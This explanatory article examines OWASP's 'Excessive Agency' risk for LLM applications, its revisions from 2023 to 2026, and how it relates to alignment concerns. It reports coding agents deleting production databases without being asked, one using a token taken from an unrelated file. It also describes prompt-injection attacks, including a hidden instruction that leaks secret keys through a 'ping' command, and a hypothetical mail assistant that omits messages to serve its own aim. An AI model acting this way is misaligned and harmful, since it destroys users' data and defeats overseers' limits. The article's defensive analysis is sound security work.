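# "Excessive agency" in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and the problem of overreaching AI

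## Background on AI agents, least privilege and power-seeking

Excessive agency is a category of security vulnerability in applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The category comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as a vulnerability that allows a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output to cause damaging actions, and attributes it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, describe a similar-sounding problem in which a capable system may seek resources and access that nobody gave it, because these help it achieve whatever goal it has.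 It is disputable whether OWASP's category captures that problem or reduces it to a mistake in configuring access.

### One deletion, two questions

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, the copy of the system where engineers test changes. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic. The founder, Crane, recounts what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, searched for an API token, a string of characters that software uses in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that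 hosted PocketOS's systems, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway restored the deleted data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. By then, Crane had spent a Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

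A security engineer would ask why the agent could delete the database. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it carried authority over everything in the account. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent called an older API route that deleted immediately, without asking for confirmation. Railway's Abdelwahab concedes most of this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two companies, which both have an interest in the answer, disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to narrow one, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

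An alignment researcher asks why the agent did it. Many people who hit a credential error on a test system would have stopped and asked, even if a stray token was available. Crane's agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. When Crane asked why it had done so, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That reply is weak evidence, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to an accusing question, and it may not describe what produced the action. Abdelwahab points out that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated. His explanation, that a next-word predictor will do what next-word predictors do, does little to answer the researcher's question.

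Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) described an earlier, similar case in which an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

### OWASP and its Top 10 lists

OWASP started in December 2001 and became a US non-profit in 2004. It has more than 250 local chapters and runs over 275 projects, which produce standards, documents and tools that anyone can use for free. Its best-known product, which dates from 2003, is the Top 10, a list of serious risks to web applications.

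A Top 10 is meant to make people aware of risks, but companies have treated the web list as an industry standard from the beginning. OWASP warns them that it is "the bare minimum and just a starting point". One difficulty is that the entries describe risks, which are often hard to test for. For example, most forms of testing cannot detect "insecure design", an entry in the 2021 web list. For requirements that a tester can verify, OWASP recommends a separate and much longer document, the Application Security Verification Standard. OWASP also discourages vendors from claiming that a product covers the whole Top 10.

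OWASP launched a project to draw up a similar list for LLM applications in May 2023. Steve Wilson, then at the security firm Contrast Security, contributed the first version, and by early 2024, according to OWASP, the project had more than 600 contributing experts from over 130 companies. OWASP intends the list for developers, data scientists and security specialists who design and build applications and plugins that use these models. OECD's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, a catalogue entry, notes that the list is not binding and provides no certification. Any influence it has comes from people choosing to follow it. OWASP (2026) counted over 10,000 downloads of the current (2026) edition within 48 hours of its release. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency ranks third in that edition, behind prompt injection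 and the disclosure of sensitive information.

Someone who builds a customer-service agent on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI can change the agent's tools, its permissions and the points at which it must ask a person, but usually has little say over how the model was trained. The OWASP list is written for such builders, so it naturally concentrates on what they control. It may leave out the model's aims more because of this audience than because of any theory of what goes wrong.

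### How an agent works

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot delete anything. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools over repeated steps to carry out a task. A tool is a function that acts on another system, for instance by reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. OWASP calls tools "extensions" in its 2025 text and notes that vendors also call them skills or plugins. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also lists external data sources, memory and planning workflows as usual parts of an agent.

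An ordinary program calls the model and carries out the actions it requests. The program sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns text. If that text is a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

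Each pass through the loop builds on the last, so an early misreading can carry forward. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix the first error.

Most useful tools also need credentials. A database or hosting service checks the token attached to a request and has no access to the model's reasoning. Railway's API handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from an engineer's command line or an automated build script.

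An agent's grant consists of the tools, permissions and freedom to act without approval that a developer or user gives it. The grant can be wider than anyone intends. A tool that only reads one folder has a narrow, predictable effect, but one that runs arbitrary commands lets the agent do nearly anything the machine's files and network connections allow. PocketOS never gave its agent the Railway token, but the agent could read the file that contained it and send requests over the network, which was enough to reach the live database.

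### Least privilege and complete mediation

The rules that OWASP recommends for such cases are older than personal computers. They come from time-sharing, in which many people ran programs and kept files on one machine and had to be protected from each other. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the standard account. Its opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, sets out eight design principles.

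Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason is that narrow privileges limit the damage from an accident or error. They add that narrow privileges make misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible, and they give the military "need-to-know" rule as an example. The argument applies regardless of why a program went wrong. For example, if PocketOS's token had allowed only changes to web domains, the agent's request would have failed.

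Complete mediation requires the system to check authority for every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and its designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since then. OWASP cites this principle by name when it advises developers to let the receiving system, rather than the model, decide whether an action is allowed.

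Complete mediation did not protect PocketOS, because a check can only enforce the existing policy. Railway's API checked the request and allowed it, since the token was valid and covered the whole account. The missing protection was closer to separation of privilege, another of the eight principles. This principle requires two keys held by different parties for an action, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. Requiring a person to approve each deletion applies the same idea to an agent.

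Saltzer and Schroeder call a change to data "unauthorized" when it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the data, whether or not it also breaks a constraint that the system enforces. By that definition, the PocketOS deletion was unauthorised even though the API permitted it. An agent overreaches when it takes actions, access or resources beyond what the people it serves authorised, so overreach also depends on those people's wishes. Access controls enforce only the wishes that somebody has turned into rules.

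### Confused deputies and prompt injection

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the time-sharing company Tymshare that had permission to write in its own directory so it could store usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user named that file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, holds authority from two sources and has no way to keep them apart.

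An LLM agent is more exposed than Hardy's compiler, which at least received the file name in a slot meant for file names. A language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and the contents of any email or web page it opens as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from material it is only supposed to read. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. In OWASP's example, an assistant summarises a person's incoming mail, and an attacker sends a message that tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker's address. The assistant has a legitimate right to read the mail, and a carelessly chosen tool also lets it send mail. The attack uses both permissions, neither of which the attacker has.

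None of the accounts of the PocketOS deletion mentions an attacker or planted text, so prompt injection cannot explain all harmful agent actions. OWASP also lists badly written prompts and poorly performing models among the triggers.

### Misalignment, instrumental goals and power-seeking

Alignment researchers use the term "misalignment" when a model, without any attacker involved, pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users do not want. Similarly, a courier paid per parcel might leave boxes out in the rain to finish the round sooner. The parcels are delivered, as the firm wanted, but by a method it would have forbidden if it had thought to.

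An instrumental goal is something that a person or system seeks because it helps with another goal. For example, someone who wants to visit a sister abroad applies for a passport. They don't want the passport for its own sake, and they would drop the application if the sister moved home.

Power-seeking is gaining or keeping resources, access or options because they are useful for many goals. A head of department who keeps unspent budget in December with no project in mind does this on a small scale, reasonably expecting that next year's plans will need money whatever they are. The behaviour need not involve malice or any wish to dominate.

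In the PocketOS incident, finding the token was plainly instrumental, since the agent used it for the deletion. It is harder to call the episode power-seeking, because nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent kept the token for later use or sought further access. Whether the agent was misaligned depends on how much weight one gives to its methods. It seems to have been trying to finish the job, and an engineer could fairly call the outcome a bad guess about which volume belonged to which environment. But even if the agent had guessed right, it would have taken a credential from an unrelated file and deleted something without being asked.

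The access an agent is given is separate from its disposition, which is what the model tends to do when its access and task are held fixed. If several models were given the same staging task, with the same token in the same file, some might stop and report the error, while others might do what Crane's agent did. The loss required both a token that could delete the database and a model inclined to use it, so changing either would have prevented it. An engineer and an alignment researcher can therefore each point to a real cause and still disagree about what went wrong.

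OWASP's definition of excessive agency applies "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", and there are three views on whether that clause is a strength. The first is that it is the entry's main strength, because limits on tools, permissions and autonomy contain the damage whether the cause is a planted instruction, a bad guess or an unwanted aim. On this view, a developer can set the limits without knowing the cause. The second is that the clause leaves out the agent's own aims, and that an agent inclined to acquire access will work against the limits the entry relies on. Third, defenders of OWASP can answer that its guidance does cover such aims, but under other names and partly in other documents, including a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

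## What the OWASP entry says and how it changed from 2023 to 2026

### Agency as something a developer grants

OWASP uses "agency" more narrowly than alignment researchers, who usually mean a capacity to pursue goals. In the 2025 entry, OWASP describes agency as the ability, granted by a developer, to call functions or connect to other systems through tools. A developer can list these abilities and remove some of them, and the same model can have a great deal of agency in one application and none in another.

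Excessive agency therefore means that a system has been given more power to act than its job requires. OWASP's examples describe functions and permissions "not needed for the intended operation of the system". A tool that deletes files is excessive in an assistant that summarises them, but not in one that clears out old backups.

OWASP also classes excessive agency as a vulnerability, which in security means a weakness that exists before anything goes wrong. An application could have excessive agency for years without harming anyone. Damage occurs when something, which OWASP calls a trigger, makes the model produce an output that leads to a harmful action.

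The 2025 text names two common triggers. One is hallucination, where a model presents false content as fact, which OWASP attributes to badly written prompts or a poorly performing model. The other is prompt injection, where the planted text may come from a malicious user, a compromised tool that the model called earlier or, in multi-agent systems, a compromised peer agent. For example, a travel-booking agent might cancel a customer's flight because it hallucinated a cancellation request or because it read one that an attacker hid on a hotel's website. In both cases, the customer loses the flight because the agent could cancel it without a check.

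The clause "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction" means that whatever the trigger, the root cause is what the application allows the model to do. An auditor can therefore look for excessive agency without running the model, by comparing the application's tools and accounts with its task. After an incident, the diagnosis is the same whether the model misread a file or an attacker misled it. But if the model's tools, permissions and autonomy fit the task exactly, the auditor has nothing to report, even if the agent later misuses them. OWASP writes that the root cause is "typically" excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, which leaves a little room for other causes, but it names none.

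A misaligned model can fit OWASP's definition, though the fit is not obvious. The definition covers "unexpected" outputs, which can include those of a model pursuing an aim its developer did not want. But it also uses the word "malfunction", which in its usual sense does not describe a model that pursues such an aim competently. OWASP does not list misalignment as a trigger. It presents its triggers only as common ones, and both groups describe a model that is mistaken or deceived.

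### Three root causes

Excessive functionality means a tool can do things the job does not require. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository and picks a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them.

A tool has excessive permissions when the account it uses on another system can do more than the job needs. For example, a tool meant only to read data might log in to a database under an identity that can also add, change and delete records, even if the tool itself has no delete function. The developer fixes this by changing the account's rights, rather than by replacing the tool as in the repository example.

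Excessive autonomy means that nobody checks an action with serious consequences. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

The PocketOS deletion involved something of each: open network access, an overpowered token and no confirmation step. But it doesn't fully match OWASP's examples of excessive permissions, in which the developer has connected a tool to an overpowered account, because Crane's agent found the credential itself. The most relevant advice in the entry is probably to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command or fetches any web address.

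OWASP focuses mostly on tools and accounts. Of the six example risks in the 2025 text, three concern functionality, two concern permissions and one concerns autonomy. The repository tool is one of the functionality examples. The other two are a tool that stayed available after developers had tried it and chosen another, and a tool meant to run one specific command that fails to block others. The other permissions example is a tool that should only open one user's files but connects through an account that can open everyone's.

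The eight preventive measures follow a similar pattern. Three reduce or narrow the tools, two narrow the permissions, one requires human approval, one puts authorisation in the receiving systems, and one calls for secure coding practices, especially the cleaning of inputs. This count is crude, since one measure can matter more than the other seven together, but none of the eight concerns choosing, training or testing a model for how it behaves. OWASP lists a poorly performing model among the triggers but does not advise using a better one. That is consistent with the "regardless" clause, because a better model would still have been granted too much.

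OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately, as steps that "will not prevent Excessive Agency" but can reduce the damage. This follows from defining the vulnerability as what the agent is able to do. Monitoring is how a company would notice an agent doing something strange, but it doesn't remove the agent's ability to do it.

A neighbouring entry, called Improper Output Handling in the 2025 list, covers applications that pass on a model's output without enough scrutiny, for instance by letting a browser run code that the model wrote. OWASP distinguishes it from Excessive Agency in a short note. The 2025 version of the note still uses the entry's 2023 name, Insecure Output Handling. Much of the 2025 wording comes straight from the earlier edition.

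### What OWASP means by autonomy

OWASP's excessive autonomy arises when an application or tool "fails to independently verify and approve high-impact actions". The failure is a missing check in the software around the model. People often use "autonomous" differently, to describe a system that works for a long time without direction or decides for itself what to do next.

A system can be autonomous in one of these senses but not the other. By OWASP's description, a research agent that works overnight, chooses its own searches and revises its plan several times does not have excessive autonomy if it must wait for a person's approval before it sends or deletes anything. A simple chatbot that deletes a folder in response to one ambiguous message has excessive autonomy, although most people would call it less autonomous than the research agent.

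OWASP recommends putting the approval check outside the model. For an application that writes and publishes social media posts, it advises building the approval step into the tool that publishes them. An instruction telling the model to ask first works only if the model follows it, and Crane's written instructions did not stop the PocketOS agent.

The wording on human approval has loosened. A 2023 draft described the risk as a failure to verify high-impact actions "with a human operator". OWASP's *LLM08*, the entry in the 2023 edition, omitted that phrase, so an automatic check could arguably satisfy the description. It also advised developers to have a human approve "all actions", even though it described the risk as unchecked high-impact ones. The 2025 text removed this mismatch by requiring approval only for high-impact actions.

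This change was practical, because an agent that has to read a hundred files would otherwise ask permission a hundred times, and the person answering would soon stop reading the requests. But the change leaves developers to decide beforehand which actions have a high impact. OWASP gives examples, such as deleting documents and publishing posts, but no test for deciding.

### From "inadequate AI alignment" to excessive agency

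The first version of the list, 0.1, had no entry on excessive agency. Wilson wrote it alone over a weekend in spring 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means*. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, he recalls showing ChatGPT examples from the list for web applications and asking it to generate a similar list for language models. He then sent the result to Jeff Williams, an OWASP founder.

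The first public draft, which Trend Micro dates to May 2023, listed "Inadequate AI alignment" as its seventh item. The item covered cases in which a model's objectives and behaviour do not match its intended use. Security Boulevard's *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (2023) and ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* reproduce it.

By draft 0.5, which OWASP (2023) published on 1 July, the alignment item had gone and Excessive Agency had appeared in eighth place. The alignment item had been the only heading that located a fault in the model's objectives. There is little evidence that OWASP swapped one for the other. Only four of the ten original headings survived: prompt injection, data leakage, overreliance and training data poisoning. Headings on sandboxing, error handling and code execution disappeared along with alignment. The alignment item may also have begun as ChatGPT's suggestion,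 in which case its presence is weak evidence of what security experts thought.

It is unclear who proposed Excessive Agency. Draft 0.5 lists its contributors but does not credit them with particular entries or explain why the group chose this one. The closest it comes to a rationale is a comparison with web security. A web page can check what a visitor types, but the visitor controls the browser and can turn the check off, so the server has to check again. The draft applies the same reasoning to models, which "should not be trusted to self-police or self-restrict", and concludes that the controls belong in the systems the model connects to.

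Draft 0.5 illustrates the reasoning with a customer-service model that can issue refunds. Its instructions limit each refund to one month's subscription fee, but a malicious customer uses prompt injection to make it refund 100 years of fees. OWASP's remedy is to enforce the one-month limit in the refund system. Removing the refund tool would not help, because the model needs it for its job and the excess is in the amount the tool will pay out.

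Draft 0.5 listed hallucination, prompt injection and badly written prompts as root causes, and advised restricting the model whichever of them applied. Draft 0.9 (OWASP, 2023) and later versions used "root cause" for excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy instead, and treated hallucination and the rest as things that might make the model malfunction. The change took about a month at most, because version 1.0 was out by 3 August, when Paganini (2023) reported on it in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!*. OWASP writes that a sub-team of at least 12 experts examined every entry for draft 0.9, but it does not explain this revision.

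The revision affects how a reader assigns responsibility. Under draft 0.5, an investigator could name prompt injection as the root cause of an incident and missing restrictions as the reason it did harm. From draft 0.9 onwards, the root cause is something the developer did or failed to do.

Draft 0.9 also included a remark that an LLM "does not have any inherent agency itself" and that applications often use its output to trigger actions. OWASP left this out of the 2023 edition but probably had not changed its mind, since every edition has kept the idea that a developer grants agency. The remark makes that assumption unusually plain, and an alignment researcher would dispute it if "agency" meant the pursuit of goals.

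### What the 2025 edition changed

Excessive Agency rose from LLM08 in the 2023 edition to LLM06 in the 2025 edition and LLM03 in the August 2026 edition, but its wording changed much less than its rank.

| Version | Position | Outputs that can lead to damage | Actions needing human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 0.5 (July 2023) | LLM08 | Any undesirable operation of the model | All |
| Draft 0.9 (2023) | LLM08 | Unexpected | All |
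| 2023 edition | LLM08 | Unexpected or ambiguous | All |
| 2025 edition | LLM06 | Unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated | High-impact |
| 2026 edition | LLM03 | Unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated | High-impact |

In 2025, OWASP added "manipulated" to the definition, which made attacks explicit there. The 2023 edition already included attacks in its single list of triggers: hallucination, direct or indirect prompt injection, a malicious plugin, badly written but harmless prompts, and a poorly performing model. The 2025 edition grouped these into honest errors and attacks, and added a compromised peer agent as a trigger.

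That addition reflects a change in what people were building. The 2023 text already mentioned an LLM "agent" that chooses which function to call. The 2025 text also describes systems that call a model repeatedly, using earlier outputs to direct later steps. In such a system, one agent's output can become another's instructions, so an attacker who controls the first may not need to reach the second. OWASP mentions only a "malicious/compromised" peer, not one that pursues an unwanted aim of its own without anyone having tampered with it.

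### The 2026 edition

OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August. The document grew from 46 pages to 122, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by the security-testing company Citadelo, but the substance of this entry barely changed. Citadelo found the same three root problems and much the same remedies as in 2025. The definition in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) also matches the 2025 one, including the phrase "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs".

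Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, a smaller climb than that of Unbounded Consumption, which covers runaway use of computing resources and went from tenth to sixth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls Excessive Agency's climb the biggest on the list, but Invicti's own summary gives these same rankings. The ranking is based mainly on a vote by practitioners, with incident records as a smaller input, so the rise reflects how serious people think the problem has become. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, quoted in ReversingLabs' report on the new edition, attributes the rise to the spread of agents with memory, tools and file access in place of simple chat interfaces.

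#### Components and actors

In 2026 OWASP distinguished between a model used as a component and one that is an actor. According to Invicti, the LLM Top 10 covers models that work as part of an application. A model becomes an actor when it has tools it can call, memory it carries between sessions and effects on other systems, and OWASP covers such models in its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

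A model that translates support tickets for a human team is a component. If the company lets it remember customers from one week to the next and issue refunds, it becomes an actor, even if it remains perfectly obedient. OWASP's criteria concern what the model can do and remember, not what it aims for, although "actor" sounds closer to what alignment researchers mean by an agent. A model with unwanted aims is still a component if it can only return text to a careful reader.

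Excessive Agency does not fit neatly on either side of this line. Calling tools is one mark of an actor, and an application without tools can hardly have excessive agency in OWASP's sense. Yet the entry remains on the list for components, with a cross-reference to the agentic list. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* treats the line as the point where a developer moves on to the agentic list. Invicti reports that OWASP regards the lists as complementary and that neither is complete on its own. Invicti's reading seems better, because an entry that stopped applying once a model had tools would cover almost nothing.

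#### Assuming that the model will be fooled

The project's leaders open the 2026 document with this advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They want developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. ReversingLabs reports that the leaders see this approach in all ten entries.

Wilson explained the reasoning to ReversingLabs by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something like a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Wilson said that when the list first appeared, prompt injection also seemed avoidable with enough care. It wasn't, because no equivalent method exists for a model's input, as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo points out. Defences can make an attack less likely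 to succeed but cannot rule it out.

Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, thinks the advice moves the problem to something security teams can control. A model's response to hostile text is probabilistic, but a database can reliably refuse a request from an account that lacks permission. Hayes also told ReversingLabs that the previous edition still reflected some hope that a model would resist being fooled. Mend.io similarly presents the new advice as changing the job.

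The change is small for this entry. In July 2023 OWASP was already telling developers not to trust models to restrict themselves, and the "regardless" clause dates from the same summer. In 2026 the project's leaders took a premise that Excessive Agency had always rested on and applied it to the whole list.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to how practitioners may apply the OWASP entry. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave an organisation less secure. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt than add more approval steps. OWASP's definition answers part of this objection, because the access needed for repairs is not excessive if self-repair is the system's job. It is harder to answer his other point, that an agent generates its behaviour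 afresh each time it runs, so nobody can review that behaviour in advance as they would a fixed program.

#### Whether misaligned aims now appear

Infosecurity Magazine, Citadelo, Invicti and SC Media have all summarized the 2026 entry, and none of them mentions a misaligned aim among its triggers. SC Media, which produced its summary in partnership with the OWASP project, still describes the risk as a system receiving more functionality, permissions or autonomy than necessary. These summaries are good evidence that the three causes remain, but weaker evidence about every trigger, because a summary can omit some.

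Other changes in the 2026 list follow the same pattern. Under Misinformation, OWASP gave more attention to failures without an attacker, in which a model's false statement leads to a wrong action. It also widened Data and Model Poisoning to include sabotage of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose. Neither description covers a model that acquires an unwanted aim through ordinary training, with no false belief and no sabotage.

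## The case for limiting access whatever the cause

Defenders of the OWASP entry can accept that it does not mention misaligned aims and argue that it does not need to. In their view, developers can decide what a model is able to do, even though nobody can reliably tell what it will try to do.

### Why security engineers start outside the model

When OWASP announced the 2026 edition, Wilson said that security must change by "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity described the work as limiting "what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". Hayes told ReversingLabs that a breach becomes "a log entry" if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of a whole database.

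*The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) lists the ordinary controls Wilson recommends: read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. Constantin also notes that Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company. Bargury and Hayes work for security vendors too, and all three firms gain if customers decide that the problem lies outside the model.

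University researchers have reached the same conclusion. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that least privilege and complete mediation have guided secure system design for five decades and should also guide agent design. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, goes further by treating the model as an operating system treats a program, as something that might attempt anything. It also names the causes that OWASP leaves open. Its requirements apply whether a forbidden action comes from outside manipulation, a model's error or a misaligned objective.

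In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) doubt that training a model can replace limits on its access. They explain that a model trained never to do something will avoid it only with some probability, which depends on the input, and that nobody can fully interpret the model's behaviour or prove that it will always follow a rule. If a model correctly refused 99% of forbidden requests and each attempt were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

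Written instructions have the same weakness. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism". It describes a test in which three models from different families received the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times. Of the 2,249 calls that finished, 85 gave no decision that the software could read. A developer can have the software treat a missing answer as a refusal, but then the protection comes from the software rather than the instruction.

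Brooker (2026), in *Agent Safety is a Box*, explains why this is hard to fix from the inside. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, agrees that alignment and careful prompting help agents succeed more often. But people use agents because they find their own way around unexpected problems, and that flexibility makes it hard to guarantee anything about how they will behave. Brooker would therefore leave the agent flexible and put a fixed layer of control around it. (Amazon sells such a layer.)

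### A bound that holds for any behaviour

The argument has a simple formal version. Let R be the set of outcomes that the grant allows, where an outcome is everything that follows from one run of the agent. Let h(x) be the harm in outcome x. The model follows some policy π, which here means a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing its next action. Every run ends somewhere in R, so for every π:

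harm under π ≤ the largest value of h(x) for any x in R

This bound does not depend on how often the model makes mistakes, how skilled an attacker is or what goal the model pursues. A hallucinating model, a hijacked model and a model pursuing its own goal follow different policies, and the bound applies to all of them.

Narrowing an AI system's permissions cannot increase the worst harm it could do, because every outcome still possible was possible before. It reduces that harm only if it rules out the worst outcomes. For example, an assistant that can wire money and rename folders is no safer in the worst case after losing the ability to rename folders. The number of tools a developer has removed is therefore a poor measure of safety.

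Narrowing access also has an advantage over retraining. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that permitting fewer actions never allows something the rules already excluded, as long as the rules keep their meaning and the system enforces them correctly. Retraining a model offers no comparable guarantee.

Brooker's example is an agent that issues refunds. Suppose a layer outside the agent rejects any refund above the original purchase price and allows only one per order. The company then knows it can lose at most the total value of its orders, without having to study the latest prompt injection attack. That is still a large sum for most shops, and the limit does not show how likely the loss is.

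The argument depends on four conditions:

1. Something outside the model enforces the limits.
2. The developer knows what R contains.
3. Permitted actions do not combine into a harm that the developer failed to consider.
4. The agent cannot enlarge R.

### The mailbox assistant under three causes

OWASP's example of a mailbox assistant illustrates the argument. The assistant only needs to read email, but it has a tool that can also send it. OWASP considers only one cause, an instruction planted by an attacker. The table adds a hallucinated command and a goal of the model's own, which in this example comes from training that rewarded the assistant for keeping the number of unanswered messages low.

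| Cause | Unwanted email | Misleading summary |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated command | Accepts an invitation because it wrongly believes the user asked it to | Gives the wrong day for a meeting |
| Injected instruction | Forwards private messages to the attacker | Leaves out a bank's fraud warning, as the attacker's email instructed |
| Aim of its own | Declines invitations so that fewer messages await a reply | Leaves out messages that need a reply |

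Two of OWASP's three fixes limit the assistant's access. The developer can choose a tool that only reads mail, or can connect to the email service through OAuth, a standard way for users to give an application limited access to an account, and request permission only to read. The email service will then block any attempt to send, even if the tool contains a sending function. Read-only access of this kind stops all three unwanted emails in the same way, and no one has to work out why the assistant tried to send them.

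OWASP's remaining fix is to have the user review each draft and press "send". This is weaker because sending is still possible and the user has to notice a bad draft, which depends partly on the cause. A user would probably spot a hallucinated reply to a stranger, but an attacker could word the planted instruction so that the draft looks routine, and a model with its own aim might also disguise the draft. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists human error among its security principles, partly because people approve requests they do not understand. OWASP also suggests limiting how many emails the assistant can send, but a single email may be enough for an attacker.

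Read-only access does not prevent the misleading summaries. The assistant has to show the user text, so R includes every summary it could write and whatever the user does after reading it. If a summary leaves out the bank's warning, the user may not call the bank, even though the assistant has broken no access rule.

OWASP covers this harm in its entry on misinformation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, that entry includes incomplete or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person's decision. Its remedies include grounding answers in authoritative sources and having the model verify claims before acting. The second remedy relies on the model to behave well, which the containment argument was meant to avoid.

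### Why a defender can ignore motive

Engineers disagree about whether it makes sense to attribute goals to a language model. At a security conference in August 2026, Dwayne McDaniel of the security company GitGuardian called agents "bits of math" and criticised people for treating them as if they were human (SC Media, 2026). An alignment researcher may think some models already pursue aims their developers did not choose. Both could still recommend read-only access for the mailbox assistant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* avoids the dispute by neither assuming nor ruling out that the model is misaligned.

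A defender can also act before anyone knows what caused an incident. Railway added a delay before deletions without knowing why the agent at PocketOS had deleted the database. If Railway had waited for a convincing account of the model's reasoning, other customers would have remained exposed, perhaps indefinitely.

Limiting access whatever the cause also helps when experts misjudge which causes are common. For the 2026 list, OWASP's team collected 7,714 incident records and could classify 6,639 of them. Practitioners had voted prompt injection the top risk, but Invicti reports that it would have fallen out of the top 10 if the ranking had used only the incident data. Practitioners had ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the data. OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to the effort companies put into stopping it, so the threat may still be large.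 Still, the records suggest that defenders who prepare mainly for attackers will overlook many plain mistakes. Read-only access protects a mailbox against attacks and mistakes, whichever are more common.

This advantage applies only to the outcomes that a limit removes. For misleading summaries, the cause still matters because it determines the fix. Better grounding in the source emails might prevent the wrong meeting date, and filtering hostile text might catch the instruction to hide a fraud warning. Neither would do much about a model that leaves out messages because of how it was rewarded. That model probably needs different training.

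### Testing the four conditions

#### Enforcement outside the model

This condition is often easy to meet. An email service checks the assistant's permissions in ordinary code, so no wording in an email can change the result. The condition is harder to meet when the rule is in plain language, such as "do not share sensitive data". Someone must turn that into a rule a computer can check, and developers often use a language model to do it. If the model translates the rule incorrectly, the system may enforce the wrong rule even though its enforcement works perfectly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that existing systems of this kind typically do not validate the translation.

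Using a second model to approve the first model's actions does not meet the condition either. The second model may catch many mistakes, but its answers are also uncertain, and an attacker can write text designed to fool both.

#### A known set of outcomes

A developer can control every tool an agent uses and still misjudge what those tools can do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it ran "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable, without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. To look up that address, the computer sent the attacker's server a query containing the keys.

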